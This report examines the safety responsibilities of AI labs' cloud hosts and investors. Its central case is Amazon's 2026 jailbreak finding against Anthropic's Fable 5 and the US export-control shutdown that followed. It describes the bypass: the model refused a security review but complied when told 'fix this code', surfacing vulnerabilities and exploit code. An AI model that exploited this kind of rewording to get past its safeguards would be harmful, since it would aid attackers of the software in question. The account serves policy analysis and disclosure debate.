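# The responsibilities of cloud providers and major investors for the safety of frontier AI models

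## What cloud companies and investors do for AI labs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that develop them, usually called labs, include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Labs like these rent most of their computing power from larger technology companies, reach many of their customers through those companies' cloud services, and have sold them shares to help cover the costs. A lab's host is a cloud company that supplies the lab's computing power, sells access to its models, or does both. A strategic investor is a shareholder that is also the lab's supplier, reseller or rival. Many companies are both hosts and strategic investors, and this report uses "partner" for either.

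Partners work closely enough with the models that they sometimes learn of a danger before any government does. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon, which both hosts and invests in Anthropic, warned US officials in June 2026 about a weakness in the model Fable 5, and within a day the government had imposed export controls (legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals). In this report, escalation means taking a safety finding beyond the lab to a government in this way. Whether a partner must escalate, may escalate, or should leave the matter with the lab depends partly on what it can know, which varies considerably by role.

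### Supplying computing power

An AI lab needs computing capacity to train its next model and to run finished models for customers (inference). Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* explains that these two uses compete because capacity is limited. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it trains and serves Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It also rents capacity from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

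A cloud provider that hosts a training run knows how much capacity the lab uses, when, and on which chips, because it has to bill for the chips and keep them running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on computing providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, describes how a provider can also combine several technical measurements to estimate how much computation a particular job used. This estimate is an upper bound, because the provider cannot know that every operation it counted belonged to that job.

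According to the same paper, however, providers do not open a lab's code, training data or model without permission unless they need to do so to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. Much of what a host "cannot see" is therefore information it has agreed not to look at. Confidential computing could add a technical barrier to that agreement, while letting the customer prove a chosen fact about a job to the provider or a regulator without handing over code or data. In 2024 the paper still recommended that providers and developers work on these techniques so that they would not slow the machines down much.

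A training host might therefore notice that a lab has started an enormous run and still not know whether the resulting model can write a working cyberattack. It may also see only part of the run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, that Anthropic uses its own software to spread work across different chips and clouds. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that suppliers may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs. This commercial information is useful to a competitor but doesn't help much in judging whether a model is dangerous.

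### Selling access to finished models

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Agent Platform let a business use models from several labs through its existing cloud account. Who else can read the business's prompts and the models' answers varies by platform and by model, and it changed in 2026.

When a lab delivers a model to Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates. The lab cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or customers' prompts, as AWS explains in *Data protection*. For ordinary models, Amazon does not normally read this traffic either. By default, Bedrock stores no inputs or outputs, and its automated abuse detection involves no human access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

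Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers from a short list of its strongest models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By November 2026 the list included Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. At first, Bedrock customers who used the listed models had to let their data leave Amazon and go to Anthropic, where staff might review it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that this annoyed customers who had chosen Bedrock because data never left it.

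Amazon has since taken over the job. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, its staff may read what the automated filters flag, and it does not share the retained data with Anthropic. For most of the OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only the flagged traffic. If a pattern of attempted misuse builds up among Bedrock customers, Amazon may therefore have evidence that Anthropic lacks, which affects who should report what. Amazon's records are also incomplete, because some eligible customers may use Fable with no data retention until the end of 2026.

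Google's arrangement appears similar. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for other companies' models, but for every version of Fable and Mythos it logs all prompts and responses, keeps them for up to 30 days, and allows authorized employees to examine flagged ones. Customers must accept a contract addendum before using these models, and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 they must also agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic tells customers that the retained data stays in Google Cloud. This is compatible with the sharing requirement if Anthropic's reviewers work on the data there, though a customer could reasonably want written confirmation.

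Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Foundry itself and monitors them for abuse. Its authorized employees may read flagged prompts, and OpenAI sees none of this. Claude also runs in Microsoft's data centres, but Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, as Microsoft announced when it put Claude on general sale. InfoQ (2026) adds that content flagged by the automatic safeguards can go to Anthropic's own safety team. Microsoft is therefore well placed to notice someone misusing an OpenAI model on Foundry, but much less so if the same person misuses Claude.

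Partners can also learn about a model through early access and by using it themselves, neither of which depends on customer traffic. Amazon and Microsoft were among the dozen launch partners of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations an early Mythos model in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 came from researchers who were stress-testing the model after its release. An outside researcher with a subscription could in principle have found the same thing, but probably could not have raised it with the White House, as Amazon did on a call that was already scheduled.

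### Owning shares

Investors mostly see financial information. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic's listing papers include an investors' rights agreement. Agreements of that type commonly entitle large shareholders to regular accounts, but they do not usually entitle anyone to safety test results. Owning shares does not by itself let an investor see prompts or model behaviour.

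Investing in an AI lab does not necessarily bring a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock, which gives holders a claim on the company's value but no vote on its decisions unless the law requires one. The holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and found that Amazon and Anthropic valued the same notes (loans that can convert into shares) $15.7 billion apart. Of eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four were named by both sides. Outsiders who want to know what a partner stands to gain or lose from a report about a lab therefore have an incomplete record.

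### How the roles combine

The ties are easiest to trace for Anthropic because of its prospectus. The table below relies mainly on *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) and *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). The information on SpaceX comes from Forlini and from Herrera and Nolan.

| Company | Computing power for Anthropic | Sells access to Claude | Stake in Anthropic | Builds rival models |
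|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, on Bedrock | Yes, in non-voting stock and notes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes, on Google Cloud | Yes, about 14% as of June 2026 | Yes, Gemini |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, on Foundry | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Indirectly, through its chips in other companies' data centres | No | Yes | No frontier rival |
| SpaceX | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes |

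Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear in every column of the table, and they are also Anthropic's customers. A company in that position has mixed motives when it finds something wrong with a Claude model. It gains as a rival if the model leaves the market, but loses as a shareholder, a supplier of computing power and a seller of Claude models. The financial stake can be large. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nolan. It seems unwise to infer from a partner's place in the table that it would want a model either withdrawn or kept on sale. SpaceX is a simpler case, based on public information, because it competes with Anthropic and rents computing power to it but has no reported stake in its success.

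### Duties, requests and choices

People who argue that a partner "had to" report a finding, or "had no business" reporting it, may be thinking of quite different kinds of duty.

The state imposes a legal duty and backs it with a penalty. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic about Fable 5, for example, threatened criminal and civil penalties. A contractual duty comes from an agreement, and usually only the other party can enforce it. Under Google's addendum for Fable and Mythos, a customer who ignores Google's questions about apparent abuse may lose access to the service. The public often cannot read such terms. Rijo found that large parts of the commercial agreements Anthropic filed with its prospectus are blacked out.

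A voluntary promise is even less binding. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when someone identifies a significant jailbreak. Breaking that promise would damage the company's reputation and might expose it to a claim that it had misled somebody, but the announcement sets no penalty. Voluntary commitments can become binding, however, as with the 30-day retention rule, which started as Anthropic's own policy and is now a condition of use for cloud customers.

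A second distinction, independent of the first, is whether a partner is free, asked or obliged to report. A partner is free to report when no law or contract prevents it, so a confidentiality clause could rule out reporting before any ethical question arises. US federal law obliges online service providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and no one would accuse a provider of disloyalty for doing so. Amazon, by contrast, was free to report the Fable finding in June and was then asked to. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding unprompted, and officials then encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan.

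The middle category is the least clear-cut. A government that makes a request may also be the partner's customer and regulator, so the partner can find the request hard to decline even though it would face no legal penalty for refusing. The categories matter for the lab's planning because it can anticipate a report that the law requires, but has no comparable way to anticipate one that depends on a partner's judgement at the time.

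### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Most of the findings at issue concern safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Anthropic uses several layers of safeguards for Fable 5. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, smaller AI systems running alongside it, check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic also lists access controls, which limit who may use a model, and offline monitoring, which searches stored traffic for misuse and is the reason for the retention rules described above.

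In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask models for similar things. A programmer looking for vulnerabilities in her own code may type the same prompt as a criminal looking for them in someone else's. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give the public something close to Mythos 5.

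Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, finding one is not in itself much cause for alarm. A partner has to find out what the jailbreak unlocks, how reliably it works, and whether weaker commercially available models would do the same without one. Those comparisons take time and access to other models.

### Where a finding can go

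The lab is the natural first place to report a flaw in its model. Software researchers follow a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before telling others. Anthropic takes reports of Fable jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform on which outside researchers submit security flaws, and said in June 2026 that it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The lab is the one that can retrain its classifiers, but it also has the most to lose from publicity, which is usually why people want someone else to be told too.

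The second possibility is an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Separately, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Sharing a finding among companies makes sense when the same technique might work on several labs' models. But an industry body cannot order a member to withdraw a product, and its members compete with one another.

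In the United States, a partner might also report a finding to the government. It could go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, or to the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that an executive order of 2 June 2026 established, or the partner could telephone a cabinet secretary. Officials can compel a lab to act, and the partner has no control over what they do with the information. They may learn of a finding even if the partner tells only the lab, since Anthropic has promised to pass on significant jailbreaks itself.

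## Amazon's warning about Fable 5, June 2026

When Amazon took its finding to officials in Washington, they were already wary of Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it insisted on contract terms that barred the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A more recent dispute concerned Mythos, a restricted model. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that were to get access. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the administration suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

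The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecommunications company a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic withdrew the access without any such threat. If the Post is right, though, some officials wanted export controls before anyone at Amazon had reported a problem with Fable.

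Anthropic still had reason to expect a quiet launch. People close to the company say that it told the government the release date several times and heard no objection or, in a stronger version, that it received explicit approval. Both versions come from Anthropic's side, and the difference matters because an official who does not object has not necessarily approved. Administration officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. That order, a week old at the launch, directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government in advance, so it is not obvious what Anthropic could have breached.

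### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday 11 June, Amazon researchers had found and documented a way past Fable's safeguards. Jassy mentioned the finding that day on his call with White House officials and then spoke to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy also told Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan, that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other labs, but the administration acted against only one lab.

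On Friday 12 June, officials talked to Anthropic for hours, starting early in the day, an official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. An Anthropic source said that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. By about 10 p.m., less than four days after the launch, Anthropic had switched both off for all customers worldwide.

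### Who told whom

Accounts differ on whether Amazon or the government initiated the contact. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the finding himself. Politico quoted another source familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model (reported in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon's public statement fits the second account slightly better. A spokesperson said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share the details.

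Both versions could be true. Officials might have asked for Amazon's general impressions of Fable, and Jassy might then have volunteered one particular result on a call about something else. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the government's request. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

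It is also uncertain how much notice Anthropic had. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, and place this before Jassy's call, but do not attribute the claim to a particular source. By Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Neither its statement that day nor its longer account of 30 June gives the date Amazon first made contact. Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to officials, so even on the account most favourable to Amazon, Anthropic had very little time to fix anything before then.

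Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and that the calls together led to the shutdown. A source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised security concerns (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026). The reports do not name the other companies or describe any findings those companies made. If six companies had each broken Fable's safeguards, that would be much stronger evidence of a serious flaw than if five were repeating one company's result. Because the other callers are anonymous, outsiders also cannot check how many of them compete with Anthropic.

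Officials have since played down the role of the calls. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments are done at CAISI, the department's testing office.

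Kessler had an interest in saying this, because an order based on a telephone tip would be harder to defend. The reported pressure from the National Security Agency gives his account some support, but the order came one day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which counts against it. Most likely, parts of the government already favoured the order, and Amazon's finding determined when it came.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

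David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and the administration's former AI "czar", gave the government's version on X on Saturday 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei declined and that the administration then "reluctantly" issued the order. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, and that Bessent had warned Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the administration's thinking summed up Anthropic's opening position for Axios as "no, we're not going to do anything".

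A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and its executives spent Friday explaining that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results.

These accounts overlap more than the word "refused" suggests. Officials wanted the flaw repaired or the model removed, Amodei argued that the flaw was too small to justify that, and Fable stayed online until Lutnick's letter came. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a real chance to repair the flaw. Herrera and Nolan describe a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, whereas the Anthropic source described only a demand to take them down. A lab probably could not retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon Anthropic may not have been able to use an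 offer of repair. If the talks really began early that morning, as the official said, Anthropic had somewhat longer, though it could still have avoided the order by pausing access while it investigated.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked when any part of the government had first raised its concern with Anthropic, whether the government had asked for a voluntary pause or repair before issuing a formal order, and whether the company had seen the facts behind the concern.

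### What the jailbreak unlocked

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable in a way that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, was milder than its second. It described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic mentioned the exploit code only in its 30 June account. Jassy told Bessent that the researchers had obtained information that people could use in cyberattacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by GeekWire. These descriptions can all be accurate, because a list of a program's flaws is useful both for repairing it and for attacking it.

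In the two weeks after the order, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same things. It reported that many could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Every model it tried also reproduced the single exploit, and the company named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that the researchers had only got into Fable's safety margin.

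The tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran them and had a great deal at stake, but the models it named are on the market, so others can repeat the comparison. The tests are less informative about what the same technique might have done with a harder target. Completing a task that a model as small as Haiku 4.5 can also complete doesn't show how much of Mythos's additional skill an attacker could have used.

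Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who has advised the US government on export controls. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any normal defender would ask, which is what the model is for. She later called the government's response a "misread of the research paper". On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, according to a Reuters story that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The signatories included security leaders at Adobe and at Nvidia, which owns a stake in Anthropic.

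### Why officials saw a serious danger

The comparison with weaker models did not persuade the administration, whose reasoning started from Anthropic's repeated warnings that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking to release to the public. Someone who fully bypasses Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos, rather than just the GPT-5.5 they would have after fully bypassing that model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Sacks thought it was hard to say a bypass was not serious if it made a cyberweapon usable.

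On this view, it mattered little that Amazon's examples were mild. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the finding convinced officials that jailbreaks reaching Mythos's real abilities were imminent. One official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that jailbreaks were possible. It aimed to keep successful ones narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring.

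Anthropic and the officials drew different conclusions from the same event. Anthropic had planned for small failures inside the safety margin, and it could point to thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The officials took a failure within days of the launch as a sign that worse ones would follow. Amazon's examples are not enough to establish which side was right. A better test would have been a sustained attempt to extend the technique to tasks that only Mythos can do, but no public account describes one.

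Officials may also have had a reason they did not share with Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group might copy the model by distillation, training another model on its answers. In Nolan's more specific version, the government suspected that the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Neither version is confirmed, and it is unclear what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that officials never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it blocks use of its products from within China. If officials did suspect Chinese access, that would help explain why they chose export law, which is otherwise an odd tool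 for getting a company to repair a filter.

### How an export order closed the models to everyone

Export controls usually work from published lists of goods and technologies, but BIS can also write privately to a single company to tell it that a particular item now needs a license. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and that the government had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their sign-off, and that this one went out without an interagency review.

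Lutnick's letter required a license for exports of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The reference to foreign persons comes from the "deemed export" rule, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

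To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality and immigration status of everyone who sent Fable a prompt. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, and the order allowed no time to build one, so Anthropic suspended access for all users. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

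The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

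Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter but described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he feared use by foreign military intelligence. He probably invoked the risk that the regulation requires without giving supporting facts. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that he did not identify any military-intelligence uses that the models would make possible.

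### Doubts about the legal basis

The main legal doubt is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown noted that these opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to a technology is not in itself a "release" of it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that the House thought BIS lacked this power.

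Lawyers have suggested several ways in which the government could answer this:

- It could rely on the weights, which are the clearest example of a controllable technology. But a control on weights would reach only the foreign employees who handle them and would leave ordinary users alone.
- It could treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this arguable, but a ban on all foreign access would then be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which returns the argument to the disputed jailbreak. The letter also named the models and not particular answers.
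- It could argue that access amounts to release because a foreign lab could distil the model from enough answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A determined engineer can work back from object code to the source code, yet the rule on deemed exports leaves object code out.

Lutnick's order also raised doubts because it applied to every foreign person, including Britons and Canadians, while the regulation on military intelligence applies only to a defined set of countries. Mayer Brown called this "without precedent" but thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for interim controls. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told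 Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems. Rozenshtein, however, found the framework at least plausible on its face.

No court decided whether the order was lawful in the one lawsuit that challenged it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's own law firm. The government could therefore still argue, for another model, that remote use is an export. Under that theory, any company that offers AI to foreign customers through the cloud, including Amazon, could need licenses.

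### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also attended. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. By Thursday 18 June, however, Politico was reporting work on a deal to restore both models. The deal would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

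The first result came on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the exemption covered more than 100 US institutions, as well as their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks". Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for users the government had accepted, while Fable 5 stayed offline because anyone could sign up for it. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of approved customers more than the safeguards.

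On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the specific technique in Amazon's report, and says it does so in over 99% of cases (CyberScoop's figure of 99.9% is higher than the one Anthropic published). Anthropic expects the answers in the remaining cases to be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore did little to prevent the public from obtaining the reported results, unless Opus 4.8 separately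 declines such requests. It did show officials that Anthropic could fix a weakness they had pointed to.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is slightly at odds with Kessler's testimony, because he named CAISI when asked who had assessed the risk. The two accounts are compatible, though, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model that officials regard as a weapon.

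Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to it. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

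Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. For customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic promised only to restore access "as quickly as possible". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Kessler told the House committee in July that labs now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway in the executive order.

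## Whether Amazon should have gone to the government

No known law required Amazon to report its finding, so Jassy had to decide for himself whether to raise it with officials. Anthropic's later tests on weaker models can't settle whether he decided well, because he did not have them on 11 June. He had his researchers' report, and almost certainly knew how the administration felt about Anthropic.

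### What Amazon could find that officials could not

A partner may have skills and access that the government lacks. Amazon employs its own security researchers, and as a member of Project Glasswing it could test Mythos as well as Fable. Moussouris, who read the researchers' paper, describes their method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they typed "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. As Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses.

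CEPA, a think tank, notes that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable before release. Within two days, Amazon's researchers documented behaviour that had not led either government to object. This is some support for relying on partners, although the official testers may have seen similar behaviour and thought it harmless. The technique needed little special access, so Amazon's main advantage was that senior officials would listen to the company.

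Moussouris denies that the technique was a bypass, which seems to go too far. Fable refused a plain request and then gave much the same help when the researchers reworded it, so the safeguard did not work as Anthropic had designed it to. She was more accurate in predicting that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, since Anthropic's new classifier also blocks more ordinary debugging. She said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2026).

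### Leaving the decision to Anthropic

Anthropic had strong financial reasons to think well of Fable. It had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed confidentially for a stock-market listing (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). A lab in that position may sincerely underrate a flaw, and reporting the flaw to someone outside the lab is a check on that.

Anthropic said in its statement about the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei had already called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in an essay published on 10 June, two days before the order.

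Amazon, however, had too much to gain or lose to be the kind of third party Amodei had in mind. Officials have weaknesses as judges too. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) contrasts the "huge commercial incentives" of companies with the risk that governments will make high-stakes decisions in secret. In this case, Anthropic's assessment of Amazon's examples held up better than the officials'. But a lab with a truly dangerous model would probably have sounded just as confident on 12 June, so the fact that Anthropic was right is not a good reason to think Amazon should have kept quiet.

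Amazon also had to consider its other customers. In a statement about the affair, its spokesperson stressed that it serves many private and public organizations. Those organizations would have been among the targets if Fable had given attackers something new, and a lab is less likely than their cloud provider to take that risk fully into account.

The same concern would have justified steps within Amazon's own business, though. Amazon could have paused sales of Fable on Bedrock while Anthropic worked on a fix, if its contract allowed that, but press accounts from that week do not mention any such step. The shutdown then ended Bedrock customers' access to Fable anyway. A spokesperson confirmed that the shutdown affected AWS itself, according to the Miami Herald.

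### Reporting before comparing

Moussouris's description suggests that Amazon had tried at least one other model before Jassy raised the alarm, which weakens the objection that no one had checked whether other models would do the same thing. Amazon's researchers gave the tasks to Opus, Anthropic's less capable model, as well as to Fable and Mythos. If Opus produced similar repairs, Amazon's own results already indicated that Fable added little. Moussouris does not give the Opus results separately, and it is unclear whether Jassy mentioned them to Bessent. Jassy's remark that every frontier model worried him may have been a loose version of the same point.

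The paper's findings seem to have been fairly modest. GeekWire reported that Andrew Morris, founder of the cybersecurity firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that the paper showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, which was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Amazon did not claim Fable could search the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for security bugs. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a "proof of concept" (a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable) into a fully autonomous attack.

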